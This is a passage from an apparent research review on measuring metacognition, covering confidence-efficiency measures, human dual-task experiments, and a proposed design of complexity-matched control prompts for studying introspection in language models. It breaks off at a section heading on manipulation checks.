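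*Reward monitoring in the frontopolar cortex of macaques* lists many proposed functions of the frontopolar cortex, including thought that doesn't depend on outside stimuli, retrieving memories, branching, exploring alternatives and signalling uncertainty. Ramnani and Owen, cited in *Reasoning with Linear Orders*, propose more broadly that the region integrates the outcomes of two or more separate operations in pursuit of a higher goal. Confidence ratings would fit this description if people make them by combining a decision with an assessment of the evidence, but puzzles with two relations would fit it too.

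The problem also affects much larger datasets. In 2015, Lieberman and Eisenberger used Neurosynth, a database of published imaging results, to argue that the dACC is selective for pain. In *Still not selective*, Yarkoni disputes that Neurosynth supports their main conclusions.

Finer patterns of activity might distinguish processes that share a brain region. Chen, Vashel and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable engagement in rostrolateral prefrontal cortex during retrieval monitoring and relational reasoning*, scanned 35 adults during four versions of a reasoning task and a memory task in which they judged whether two words had appeared together before or came from different pairs. Activity for memory and reasoning overlapped strongly in the rostrolateral prefrontal cortex when averaged over the group, but each person's most active points overlapped only weakly, and the amount of overlap varied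 a lot from person to person.

Averaging across people can create such an overlap. If one person's memory area lies slightly above their reasoning area and another person's lies slightly below, the two averaged maps can overlap even though the areas don't overlap in either person. A pattern measured separately in each person could therefore be more selective than the region as a whole.

But the memory comparison doesn't isolate monitoring. Chen and colleagues consider the slower responses and greater RLPFC activity for recombined pairs consistent with people monitoring what they retrieved more. Time on task could also produce both, and people may have to relate each word to its original partner to recognise a recombined pair. The weak overlap within individuals may therefore reflect a difference between two kinds of relational work rather than between monitoring and reasoning.

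## Confidence judgements under a second task

Brain scans can show that self-monitoring and other demanding work activate the same region, but not whether the two compete for a limited capacity. Researchers can test for competition more directly by varying load instead of matching it. They give people a second task to do alongside the first, and measure whether their judgements of their own answers get worse by more than the change in their performance would predict.

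### Measuring how informative confidence is

Suppose people see two noisy patches, one of which contains faint stripes. They say whether the stripes are on the left or the right, then rate their confidence as high or low. The usual measure of performance is again d′, the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate after both are converted to standard normal units. Here the hit rate is how often a person answers "right" when the stripes are on the right, and the false-alarm rate is how often they answer "right" when the stripes are on the left. With rates of 75% and 25%, d′ is 0.674 − (−0.674), or about 1.35.

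A second measure, meta-d′, describes the confidence ratings. It is the d′ that would produce the observed ratings if confidence made full use of the evidence behind each decision. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio, or metacognitive efficiency:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

Two imaginary people, Ana and Ben, are equally accurate over 400 trials:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 300 | 300 |
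| d′ | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| High confidence when correct | 200 of 300 | 188 of 300 |
| High confidence when wrong | 35 of 100 | 47 of 100 |
| meta-d′ | 1.35 | 0.67 |
| M-ratio | 1 | 0.5 |

Both give 235 high ratings, so Ana isn't more confident overall. Her ratings just distinguish better between her correct answers and her errors.

To calculate meta-d′, researchers assume that the evidence on each trial is a number drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +d′/2 if the stripes are on the right and −d′/2 if they are on the left. People answer "right" if the number is positive, and they are highly confident if it is further from zero than some threshold. With a d′ of 1.35 and a threshold of 0.67, they give a confident correct answer on 50% of trials and a confident wrong one on 8.9%, which matches Ana's results. No threshold reproduces Ben's ratings with that d′.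 His ratings fit a d′ of 0.67, which is his meta-d′, so his confidence is only as informative as that of a perfect self-monitor who gets 63% of the answers right.

### Matching accuracy and the bias from staircases

Meta-d′ rises when a task gets easier, even if people are no better at monitoring themselves. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, found that meta-d′ was higher in easy conditions than in difficult ones by an average of 2.47 standard deviations. Dividing meta-d′ by d′, which gives the M-ratio, removed most of this dependence. The M-ratio was slightly lower in easy conditions, by 0.18 standard deviations. It is also unstable when d′ is small, because a measurement error of 0.1 matters far more to a d′ of 0.3 than to one of 1.5. Matching accuracy before comparing confidence is therefore still useful.

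Researchers often hold accuracy steady with a staircase, a procedure that adjusts difficulty based on previous answers. The staircase in the face-or-house experiment made the task harder only after two correct answers in a row. Such a staircase settles at the difficulty where the chance of two correct answers in a row is 50%, so p² = 0.5 and accuracy p is about 71%.

But a staircase mixes easier and harder trials, which can make people's self-monitoring look better than it is. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) illustrates this with an extreme case in which half the trials have no visible target and half have an obvious one. People guess when they see no target and are always right when it is obvious, so they are 75% correct overall, like Ana. If they are confident only when the target is obvious, they give high ratings to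 200 of 300 correct answers and to none of their 100 errors. This looks better than Ana's monitoring, but they only had to notice which trials were hard. Language models whose confidence follows the general difficulty of questions have the same advantage.

Rahnev and Fleming measured the bias in data from 31 people who had judged visual contrast under a staircase. For each person, they compared the trials at the most common contrast with all trials. Sensitivity was about the same, but the M-ratio was 0.178 higher when they included every contrast (Cohen's d = 0.59). The result held when they equalised the number of trials. The increase was also larger for people whose contrasts had varied more (r = 0.42). This correlation is harder to interpret because the increase is calculated by subtracting the M-ratio at the most common contrast, which was lower in people whose contrasts had varied more.

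Rahnev and Fleming recommend using a single fixed difficulty level where possible. Even this doesn't fully remove the bias, because attention can vary from trial to trial. The problem is especially relevant to dual-task experiments, where the second task may make attention less steady. Some trials then become much harder than others, and the resulting rise in the M-ratio could hide a real decline in monitoring.

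### Alphabetising letters while judging a picture

Maniscalco and Lau (2015), in *Manipulation of working memory contents selectively impairs metacognitive sensitivity*, added a memory task to a visual one. Students saw either one letter or a string of four, and mentally sorted the string into alphabetical order. They then saw two noisy patches for 33 milliseconds, decided which contained stripes, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Finally, they answered a question about the sorted string. For example, "T-3" after "TMLS" meant "Is T the third letter in the sorted string?" The correct answer was no, because the sorted string is "LMST".

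Some four-letter strings were already mostly in order, while others were scrambled and needed more sorting. Both kinds required people to remember four letters, so comparing them separates manipulating the contents of memory from merely holding them. After one exclusion in each experiment, the analysis included 22 people in the first and 29 in the second:

| Experiment and string | d′ | meta-d′ | M-ratio |
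|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one letter | 1.88 | 1.26 | 0.74 |
| 1: four letters, mostly ordered | 1.61 | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| 1: four letters, scrambled | 1.63 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| 2: one letter | 1.96 | 1.25 | 0.68 |
| 2: four letters, mostly ordered | 1.59 | 1.07 | 0.71 |
| 2: four letters, scrambled | 1.84 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

The M-ratios are averages of individual ratios, so they differ from the average meta-d′ divided by the average d′.

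Holding four letters instead of one lowered both d′ and meta-d′, but the M-ratio did not fall significantly (p = 0.16). The M-ratio was lower for scrambled strings than for mostly ordered ones (F(1, 49) = 8.12, p = 0.006), a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations of the individual changes. In the second experiment, d′ was higher with scrambled strings, which alone would lower the ratio. But meta-d′ also fell in both experiments, so the change in d′ can't explain the whole result.

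Maniscalco and Lau argue that a general shortage of attention should have impaired the visual decisions too. They suggest that sorting letters and judging confidence share a mechanism, perhaps one that re-represents information already in the mind or one that applies a rule to turn that information into a response. They also consider whether people had to hold their visual decision in memory to rate it. People usually gave their rating within 400 milliseconds of the decision, and memory load did not change how long they took, so the rating itself probably added little load.

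The manipulation check is less convincing because people answered the memory question just as accurately and quickly for scrambled strings as for mostly ordered ones. The experiment therefore provides no independent evidence that scrambled strings were more demanding. The string stayed on the screen for two seconds and the patches followed half a second later, so some people may have finished sorting before they had to judge the picture.

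The second experiment also had only about 50 trials for each type of four-letter string, and the first had about 100. Rahnev recommends at least 100 per person, because with 50 trials the correlation between scores from odd and even trials averaged only 0.42 across the 17 measures he tested. Such low reliability is a bigger problem for comparing individuals than for comparing conditions within the same people. The result also appeared in both experiments when Maniscalco and Lau pooled the data across people, although less clearly in the first.

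### Judging colour and motion together

Konishi, Compain and colleagues (2020), in *Resilience of perceptual metacognition in a dual-task paradigm*, used two visual tasks with the same display, in which white dots moved up or down among red and blue dots. In some blocks, people judged only the direction of motion or only whether there were more red or blue dots. In other blocks, they judged both. They rated their confidence in every answer on a scale from 50 to 100.

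The analysis covered 87 people in four experiments, with 180 trials in each condition. Three experiments used a staircase that made the task slightly harder after a correct answer and easier by a larger step after an error. The smaller step was 0.2845 times the larger one, so the steps balance when (1 − p)/p = 0.2845, where p is accuracy. This gives an accuracy of 78%. The fourth experiment used fixed stimuli.

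Doing both tasks made people slower, by roughly 0.4 seconds for colour and 0.6 seconds for motion. It also made them less sensitive to colour (F(1, 86) = 45.88, η² = 0.108) but not measurably less sensitive to motion. The fitted M-ratios were:

| Judgement | One task | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Motion | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The M-ratio for colour rose significantly (F = 17.52, p < 0.001, η² = 0.044), by about 0.45 standard deviations of the individual changes. Maniscalco and Lau found a fall of similar size. The M-ratio for motion dropped slightly, but not significantly (p = 0.20), and a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by a factor of 3.3, which is only moderate evidence.

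Staircase bias is a possible concern, but Konishi and colleagues found that differences in stimulus variability could not explain the benefit for colour, and neither could longer response times, greater motivation or trading one task off against the other. They also found no sign that the second task impaired monitoring in the experiment with fixed stimuli, but only 18 of its 31 participants remained after exclusions, so this is a fairly small check.

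### Explaining the disagreement

The kind of work may explain much of the difference. People judging colour and motion have to keep two decisions apart, but they don't have to rearrange anything in memory. Konishi and colleagues point out that their result agrees with the finding for mostly ordered strings, where efficiency didn't fall either. On this view, monitoring suffers only when people have to manipulate the extra information they are holding.

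The total amount of work could matter too. *Multitasking costs on metacognition in a triple-task paradigm* (2021), from the same research group, did report impaired metacognition. People tracked a target, judged a visual stimulus, and compared each sound with the one two places earlier, either separately or all at once. The sound task requires people to constantly update their memory, but three tasks also involve more total work than two, so the result doesn't show whether the kind or the amount of work caused the impairment.

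Noise could explain why efficiency rose for colour. Suppose that visual noise affects the decision, and that confidence is subject to the same noise plus some of its own. Then, roughly,

M-ratio = visual noise / √(visual noise² + confidence noise²)

If visual noise and confidence noise are both 1, the efficiency ratio is 0.71. If a second task raises visual noise to 1.5, the ratio rises to 0.83, even though confidence noise is unchanged. A staircase doesn't prevent this, because making the stimulus clearer restores accuracy without removing the noise. Konishi and colleagues note that other research has found higher efficiency with more sensory noise. The increase in efficiency they found may therefore reflect noisier perception rather than better monitoring, and it could have hidden a small decline in monitoring.

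Incentives also differed between the studies. Maniscalco and Lau gave feedback only on the memory task, which may have encouraged people to neglect their confidence ratings. Konishi and colleagues paid people partly for accurate confidence in their first two experiments. They paid a fixed amount in the other two and still found no impairment in confidence judgements, so payment is unlikely to be the main reason the results differed.

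Other studies are also divided. *Restricted Access to Working Memory Does Not Prevent Cumulative Score Improvement* found no effect of memory load on metacognitive efficiency, but efficiency was fairly low in every condition, so it had less room to fall. In *Cognitive Control and Metacognition*, Guzda, Siedlecka and Gruszka (2026) had people name the ink colour of a word and report whether a line appeared above it, below it or not at all. Exploratory analyses showed lower efficiency when there was a line. But in the first experiment, people gave a single confidence rating for both answers, and judging two uncertain answers together may have been harder in itself.

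Rahnev says that researchers debate how working memory load affects metacognitive ability. He finds no measure clearly better than the M-ratio and recommends it as the default, preferably alongside others. Switching measures is therefore unlikely to settle the debate unless the experiments also use comparable second tasks.

### Evidence for shared or separate resources

The interpretation depends on how performance and efficiency change together as load increases:

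| d′ | M-ratio | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Falls | Monitoring shares a resource with the second task that the first task hardly needs |
| Falls | Falls | Load impairs monitoring by more than the drop in performance explains |
| Falls | Unchanged | Load impairs the first task, with no sign of a separate effect on monitoring |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Monitoring uses separate resources, or the second task was too easy |

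Maniscalco and Lau's comparison of scrambled and ordered strings fits the first row. To show that monitoring and the second task use separate resources, researchers would need evidence that the second task is demanding, several levels of load, and an M-ratio that stays nearly constant across them. They would also need to check that people aren't protecting their monitoring at the expense of the second task. If the two share resources, asking for confidence ratings should make people worse at alphabetising. Both studies asked for confidence on every trial, so they can't test this.

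Even the first pattern doesn't identify the shared resource. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* reports that people judged their confidence less accurately while doing a second task that required reasoning about other minds. The researchers acknowledge that any second task might have had this effect. To rule that out, they would need an equally demanding second task that doesn't involve other minds, just as an introspective prompt needs a complexity-matched control. With a language model, researchers could look for the same patterns by steering its activations instead of adding a task.

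If language models also use the same resources for monitoring and for manipulating information, activations will be harder to compare. A heavy load might then reduce monitoring, which the additive model doesn't allow for. If a control prompt requires the same manipulation as the introspective one, subtracting its activations could remove part of the monitoring signal along with the load.

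## Writing a complex control prompt without introspection

The following proposed procedure for writing complexity-matched controls is based on what worked and failed in the earlier cases, but nobody has validated it as a whole. It separately varies how many operations a prompt requires and whether those operations concern the model's own processing.

No published study appears to have crossed task complexity with introspection, although several come close. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues crossed four descriptions of concept injection with six background conditions, including filler and a gardening text of similar length. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) crossed technical or relational content with first-person or impersonal wording. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, added second tasks to fixed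 problems, but they were studying reasoning rather than introspection. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested self-knowledge under memory load but left the study of activations to future work.

The proposed steps are:

1. Choose a base task with a correct answer.
2. Write three operations that concern the model's own processing.
3. Give each one a partner that concerns the text, with the same reply format, timing and dependence on earlier steps.
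4. Check that an outsider with the same text could carry out each partner operation.
5. Remove wording that requests monitoring indirectly.
6. Write versions with one, two and three operations, and a version in which the results have to be combined.
7. Add a control that mentions the model and a control about someone else's reasoning.
8. Repeat all this with other texts, operations and wordings.

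### An example with two families of prompts

In this example, the model reads a story one sentence at a time and names the person most likely to have a missing key. The researcher sends each sentence only after the model has replied to the previous one, because a model with the whole story in front of it could simply look up the next topic. The base prompt is:

> You will receive six sentences about a missing key, one at a time. After each one, write the name of the person most likely to have the key: Ruth, Omar or Lena. Write nothing else.

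The introspective prompt with three operations is:

> You will receive six sentences about a missing key, one at a time. After each one, write the name of the person most likely to have the key: Ruth, Omar or Lena. On the same line, add:
>
> 1. Your certainty given the sentences so far, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).
> 2. Whether your strategy differs from the previous one (yes or no).
> 3. Whether your next name will be wrong (yes or no).
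>
> Write nothing else.

The matched control is:

> You will receive six sentences about a missing key, one at a time. After each one, write the name of the person most likely to have the key: Ruth, Omar or Lena. On the same line, add:
>
> 1. The formality of the sentences so far, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).
> 2. Whether the tense differs from that of the previous sentence (yes or no).
> 3. Whether the next sentence will have a new topic (yes or no).
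>
> Write nothing else.

The three pairs of lines have 13, 11 and 10 words each. The researcher should also compare their lengths in tokens, since the model may split "strategy" and "tense" differently. A story could run as follows:

| Sentence | Best name so far | Formality | Tense | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth locked the office on Monday evening. | Ruth | Medium | Past | Ruth |
| She then gave the key to somebody, no idea who. | Omar or Lena | Low | Past | Ruth |
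| Lena was not present in the building on Monday. | Omar | High | Past | Lena |
| Omar's always borrowing keys. | Omar | Low | Present | Omar |
| He keeps them in his blue coat. | Omar | Medium | Present | Omar |
| He will return the office key on Friday. | Omar | Medium | Future | Omar |

After the fourth sentence, a good reply to the control prompt would be "Omar, 3, yes, no". The tense has just changed from past to present, and a seventh-grader could guess that the next sentence will still be about Omar. A reply to the introspective prompt might be "Omar, 4, no, no", which has the same form. It is best to leave the first and last replies out of the analysis, because no sentence comes before the first or after the last.

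In this story, the best name stays the same from the third sentence on, so the model's certainty might hardly vary while the tense and topic keep changing. A full set of stories should include some in which late clues point to someone else.

### Matching each pair of operations

The pairs match in format and timing, but they match less well in what the model needs to know:

| Pair | Reply | Information needed | Remaining difference |
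|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty and formality | 1 to 5 | All sentences so far | Certainty depends on the clues, formality on the style |
| Change of strategy and change of tense | Yes or no | The current and previous step | The text contains the earlier tense but not the earlier strategy |
| Next error and next topic | Yes or no | An expectation about the next step | The model writes the next name but not the next sentence |

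The formality line includes the words "so far" so that the rating depends on all the preceding text, just as the model's certainty about the culprit should depend on all the clues. If the control only required a rating of the latest sentence, the model could ignore everything before it.

The strategy pair is harder to match. The attention blocks can retrieve an earlier tense from the text, but the model's earlier strategy isn't written there. The control would be a closer match if it asked about something the text only implies, such as whether the speaker's mood has changed. The difference in the third pair can't be removed, because predicting the model's own error is what makes that operation introspective.

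We can sort operations into the two families by asking what a stranger could do with the same text but no information about the model. The stranger could judge the text's formality and tense, and could guess the next topic about as well as the model, but couldn't know how certain the model is.

An introspective prompt doesn't guarantee introspection either. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* requires, among other things, that an introspective report correctly describe the internal state, but a model can write "4" just because it is a plausible number. The comparison therefore estimates the effect of requesting monitoring, which may be smaller than the effect of monitoring itself.

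The researcher makes the versions with fewer operations by leaving out lines. Each family then has three prompts with one operation, three with two and one with three, so the two families have 14 prompts in total, plus the base prompt. Using every combination matters because if the only one-operation prompt were about certainty, an apparent effect of adding operations could come from the content of the strategy or error line instead. The order of the lines should also vary.

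New wordings are also important, because otherwise a probe could succeed by detecting a word such as "certainty". Doubt, confidence and surprise could replace some of the introspective operations, and politeness, vividness and repetition could replace some of the textual ones.

### Relational complexity

Two prompts that each require three operations can still differ a lot in load. In *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (1998), Halford, Wilson and Phillips measure complexity by the number of interacting variables a person has to represent at once. One of their examples is choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on money, it relates two variables, money and restaurant. If the importance of the occasion changes how much money matters, it relates three, and hunger can add a fourth.

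Halford and colleagues define a task's complexity by its most complex step, assuming that the person uses the least demanding strategy available. Counting peas in a box is therefore simple despite its many steps.

These two instructions both require three ratings:

- Separate: "Rate the sentence's formality, politeness and vividness from 1 to 5."
- Combined: "Rate the sentence's formality, politeness and vividness from 1 to 5, but write only the middle rating."

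In the separate version, the model can write one rating and move on to the next, but in the combined version it needs all three before it can reply, because no single rating determines the answer. For example, if the ratings are 2, 5 and 4, the answer is 4, but changing the 2 to a 5 would make the answer 5.

Halford and colleagues compare such cases by counting possible combinations. A relation between k variables that can each take s values has s^k possible combinations. Suppose that each rating depends on one property of the sentence, and that properties and ratings have five levels. The separate version then involves three relations between two variables, with 3 × 5² = 75 combinations. Picking the middle rating relates four variables (the three ratings and the answer), which gives 5⁴ = 625 combinations. The combined version also adds the operation of picking the middle rating, so both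 families of prompts need that operation in the same place. The matching introspective prompt could use ratings of certainty, effort and surprise.

People can apparently handle about four variables at once. When the researchers asked 30 academics and graduate students for the most complex statistical interaction they could interpret with confidence, 10 said two-way, 14 said three-way and 6 said four-way. A three-way interaction has four variables, counting three factors and the outcome. These are self-reports, although Halford and colleagues cite other kinds of studies with similar estimates. Language models may have different limits, so relational complexity can guide how we write prompts for them but doesn't measure their load.

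People reduce complexity by segmentation and chunking, and both matter for matching. Segmentation means dividing a task into steps and doing them one after another. A model can do this whenever it is allowed to write down intermediate results, so the two families have to allow the same amount of writing. Chunking means treating several variables as one. A driver can read speed from a dial without thinking about distance and time, but has to consider both again to work out how a longer route would change the speed. Chunking takes experience, so a model that has often seen formality ratings may treat formality as a single quality, while an unusual introspective rating might still require several judgements.

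### What a second task costs a language model

Gupta and colleagues tested this kind of addition with CogLoadBench, a benchmark that keeps a problem fixed and changes how the prompt presents it. One test added a second task: remembering three words, counting a keyword or doing arithmetic. The average accuracy of five open models on 200 problems of each type was:

| Problem | No second task | Remembering | Counting | Arithmetic |
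|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 88.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Chains of facts | 97.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Analogies | 45.0% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

Each column adds one task, but the effect on accuracy depends on the task and the problem. Remembering three words made no measurable difference in mathematics but lowered accuracy on analogies by 6.5 points. Counting had the largest effect in mathematics. An introspective operation and its partner could therefore differ in load even though each counts as one operation.

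Load can also rise without any new operation. CogLoadBench prompts contain other problems besides the one to solve. When Gupta and colleagues shuffled the steps within each mathematics problem, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 76.3%. When they mixed the steps of different problems together, it fell to 55.1%. The model had the same statements in both cases, but they were harder to connect. The clues in the key story must therefore come in the same order in every condition.

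More instructions can make a task easier. In a pilot study for *United Minds or Isolated Agents?*, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, fell on hard tasks as the instructions became more complex. The researchers suggest that good instructions help the model focus. If so, a control prompt with a clear format could put less load on the model than a vague introspective prompt with fewer instructions.

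Activations also differ clearly between prompts that don't ask for introspection. A probe on the hidden state at the last token of the question perfectly separated prompts with a second task from prompts without one, on problems held out from training. The second task also changed the wording, so the probe may have detected that rather than load.

### Wording that requests monitoring indirectly

Everyday instructions can bring monitoring back into a control prompt:

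| Wording | Possible effect | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| "Check your work." | The model evaluates its own answer | "Write whether the first and last sentences name the same person." |
| "Make sure you use one line." | It compares its output with a goal | "Use one line." |
| "Keep track of where you are." | It monitors its own progress | "Begin each reply with the number of the sentence." |
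| "Notice when the tense changes." | It attends to what it has noticed | "Write 'yes' if the tense differs." |
| "Break the task into steps." | It plans its own work | "Write the name, then the number." |
| "Take your time and think carefully." | It regulates its own effort | Leave it out |
| "Don't think about your own reasoning." | Its reasoning becomes a topic | Leave it out |

The repaired versions keep the same kind of work where possible. Numbering the replies still requires the model to track which sentence it has reached, but it can do this from the text. The first repair keeps a comparison but applies it to the story instead of the model's answer. Some of these phrases may have little effect, since a model might process "make sure you use one line" the same way as "use one line", but removing them has no downside.

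The case against the last phrase is stronger. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, models told not to think about a word often still represented it above baseline. Telling a model not to introspect might similarly activate representations related to introspection.

Instructions to plan are less obviously metacognitive, but psychologists often count planning as metacognition. The questionnaire in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) measures metacognition with items such as setting specific goals, identifying and checking a task's requirements, and breaking the task into steps. Giving the steps in the control prompt is therefore safer than having the model work them out.

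*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* uses the phrase "Remain disciplined" in its self-referential prompt and in its controls about Roman history and consciousness. Because all three prompts contain the phrase, it doesn't bias the comparison by itself. But it could lead the model to regulate its own behaviour in the control conditions, which would make a real effect of monitoring look smaller.

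A single word can also make a model more likely to correct itself. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gave models a wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Models corrected the error much less often when it was in their own reply, but adding "Wait" after it reduced this gap by 89.3%. "But" and "However" had weaker effects. These words followed the model's own answer, so a "however" in one of the story's sentences is probably harmless, but example replies in a control prompt shouldn't include such words.

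The same care can improve the numbered-list control in *When Models Examine Themselves*. Its self-examination prompt also tells the model to invent vocabulary, and the model may end without a final word. A control about a forest could require these things and make each step depend on the one before:

> Write 1,000 numbered steps in one response. Each step describes one change in an imaginary forest since the previous step. Invent words for the changes, if there are any. End with one word for the whole forest, or with no word.

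### Why difficulty is a poor control for certainty

Rating difficulty may itself involve monitoring, so a difficulty rating may be a poor control for a certainty rating, even though both are numbers about the same item. *Before you &lt;think&gt;, monitor* (2025) uses a difficulty rating from 0 to 1 as its monitoring step, and the rating goes up after an attempt with low evaluation scores. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) includes a feeling of complexity among metacognitive experiences.

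Suppose that monitoring raises the activation measure by 6 and that everything else is equal. The measure is then 6 higher for a certainty rating than for a formality rating. If the model monitors itself just as much when it rates difficulty, the difference between certainty and difficulty is zero. The difference would also be zero if the model didn't monitor itself at all and based both ratings on features of the question, such as its length, so a null result can't distinguish these cases.

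The question "How hard would most people find this?" is less likely to lead to self-monitoring, but a model could still answer it by considering its own difficulty with the item. Asking about formality is safer because formality has little to do with whether the model can solve the item. This also has to be true of the particular stories, because if all the formal sentences contained the decisive clues, formality and certainty would rise together.

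A difficulty prompt is still useful as an additional condition. Moran and Whiting found that a signal shared by many models accounts for much of their stated confidence on factual questions. If activations under the certainty prompt differ from those under the formality prompt but not from those under the difficulty prompt, the model may only be judging how hard the question is. Comparing certainty with formality alone would not reveal this.

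### Mentioning the model without monitoring

The introspective lines contain the word "your", while the control lines don't. To separate self-reference from monitoring, the researcher can add facts about the model to the formality, tense and topic prompt:

> You are a language model. Your replies consist of tokens. Your training used text.

The other prompts need neutral facts of the same length:

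> This is a door key. Its teeth consist of metal. Its maker used brass.

Both additions are 14 words long and require no further operation. The facts about the model should be true and shouldn't concern its abilities. For example, Li and colleagues' statement that the model is small and error-prone could make it more cautious and lead it to check its answers.

Activations for the same text can depend on whether it belongs to the model or the user. Tsui put the same errors in the model's reply and in the user's message, then averaged the difference in activations at each error's last token. From the middle layers onward, the resulting directions were more similar across datasets than chance would predict. Tsui attributes them to conversational role, but cannot separate role from position, because the errors in the model's reply also come in a later turn. All prompts should therefore have their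 facts in the same place.

### Monitoring someone else's reasoning

The other additional control keeps words like "certainty" and "strategy" but applies them to another person. Each sentence of the story comes with a short note by a solver called Nadia, such as "Lena wasn't there, so now I'm looking at who usually borrows keys. Omar, I think." The instructions explain who Nadia is, and the three lines become:

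> 1. How certain she is given the sentences so far, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).
> 2. Whether her strategy differs from the previous one (yes or no).
> 3. Whether her next name will be wrong (yes or no).

Only one word changes in each line. The notes must appear in every condition so that the amount of text stays the same.

A similar control changed the interpretation of the concept-injection results in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. Lederman and Mahowald showed a model a conversation between a researcher and another model, and asked whether someone had injected a thought into that other model. At many of the layers they tested, a model with an injected concept said yes about the other model as often as about itself. At those layers, the injection probably made "yes" more likely for any question of this kind. At other layers, the model said yes more often about itself.

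They also asked about impossible experiences. With an injection at layer 30 and the highest strength they used for Qwen, the model claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials, and it agreed in 16.3% of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than for the introspective question but far above zero. A control with simple factual questions had not revealed this bias.

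Reasoning about someone else may be more or less work than self-monitoring. Tsui measured how much less often models correct errors in their own replies with a score called the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% of the time when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 0.65. The average blind spot across 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. In one set of mathematics problems, words such as "wait" and "however" were also 179.5% more common after the user's errors than after the model's own. A model might therefore examine Nadia's reasoning more thoroughly than its own, which would give the control the higher load.

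The control could also remove some of the monitoring. *Can LLMs Introspect?* mentions the view that people learn about their own minds through the same inferences they use for other minds. If that applied to a model, similar activations under the "your" and "her" prompts would not count against self-monitoring. A model might also judge Nadia's certainty by working out how certain it would be itself.

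### Rival explanations that each control removes

The controls have different weaknesses. In this table, "yes" means that comparing the introspective prompt with the control removes the explanation, provided that the prompts really match:

| Control | More operations | Format and timing | Mention of the model | Mental vocabulary | Judging any reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base task only | No | No | No | No | No |
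| Text operations | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Text operations with facts about the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Someone else's reasoning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

If the introspective prompt differs from all of these controls in the same way, then load, self-reference or mental vocabulary can't easily explain the result on its own, but a combination still could. For example, the phrase "your certainty" might make the model adopt a style of writing about itself, which neither "you are a language model" nor "her certainty" would do.

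A copying task could test for that. Each sentence would come with a number, and the prompt would read, "Your certainty is the number after the sentence. Copy it." The task resembles the imaging experiment in which people moved a cursor to a marked position instead of rating their confidence. Copying is simpler than rating, so it can supplement the matched controls but not replace them.

The table leaves out the gaslight condition because it addresses a different rival explanation, the detection of anything unusual. Shuffling a prompt's words, as *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* did with its own messages, keeps the same words but destroys their grammar. This controls for vocabulary better than any rewording, but a model may infer the original instruction from the words or devote computation to interpreting them.

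### Spontaneous monitoring

A serious objection to all these controls is that any complex task may cause self-monitoring. People doing several things at once often notice, without being asked, that they are losing track. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) describes some metacognitive knowledge as procedural, meaning people use it automatically and often without conscious access to it. If models have something similar, a control prompt with three operations would also cause self-monitoring.

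In the additive model, this means that M isn't zero for the control. Let m be the amount of monitoring under the control prompt as a share of that under the introspective prompt. With matched loads,

observed difference = c(1 − m)

If c = 6 and the control produces half as much monitoring, the observed difference is 3. If it produces the same amount, the difference is zero. Spontaneous monitoring can therefore hide an effect, but it can't create one unless the control produces more monitoring than the introspective prompt, so the objection weakens null results much more than positive ones.

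It also predicts how the difference should change with the number of operations. If m is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for one, two and three operations, the differences are 5.4, 4.2 and 2.4. But heavy load could produce the same decline by leaving the model less capacity for the prompted monitoring. This is a realistic possibility, since *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* reports that confidence and accuracy diverge under memory load. In principle, spontaneous monitoring should move the control's activations towards the introspective ones, while load that prevents monitoring should move the introspective activations towards the control's. However, load may shift both sets of activations by itself.

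How much models monitor themselves spontaneously probably depends on their training. The large blind spots Tsui found suggest that ordinary chat models rarely look for errors in their own replies. However, Tsui inserted those errors. When he instead presented models with errors they had made and left uncorrected, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, so they may have missed many of the others because they lacked the knowledge to recognize them. After an error in their reply, several models trained to reason at length usually begin their continuation with a word like "Wait". The two large reasoning datasets he examined contain a median of 30 and 170 such words per example, compared with none in typical chat datasets.

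Such words don't prove that a model is monitoring itself. Liu and colleagues' survey cites evidence that reasoning models have trouble using metacognitive information, and that better reasoning can come with less accurate self-monitoring. Even so, it makes sense to start with a chat model, or to switch off thinking mode as Lederman and Mahowald did with Qwen. The one-line replies in the key example also leave no room for written reflection, though the model could still monitor itself without writing it down.

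Part of the objection depends on what counts as monitoring. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* distinguishes cognitive control, which regulates thinking to reach an external goal, from metacognitive control, whose goal concerns the thinking itself. Ruling out Lena because she was absent on Monday is only cognitive control. A broader definition might count this as metacognition, but every version of the prompt, including the base task, requires it, so it should largely cancel out in the comparison.

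## Measuring and analysing the comparison

The introspective and textual prompts about the missing key have the same format and timing and nearly the same length, but one may still be harder than the other for a particular model. A researcher should check this before comparing activations.

### Manipulation checks

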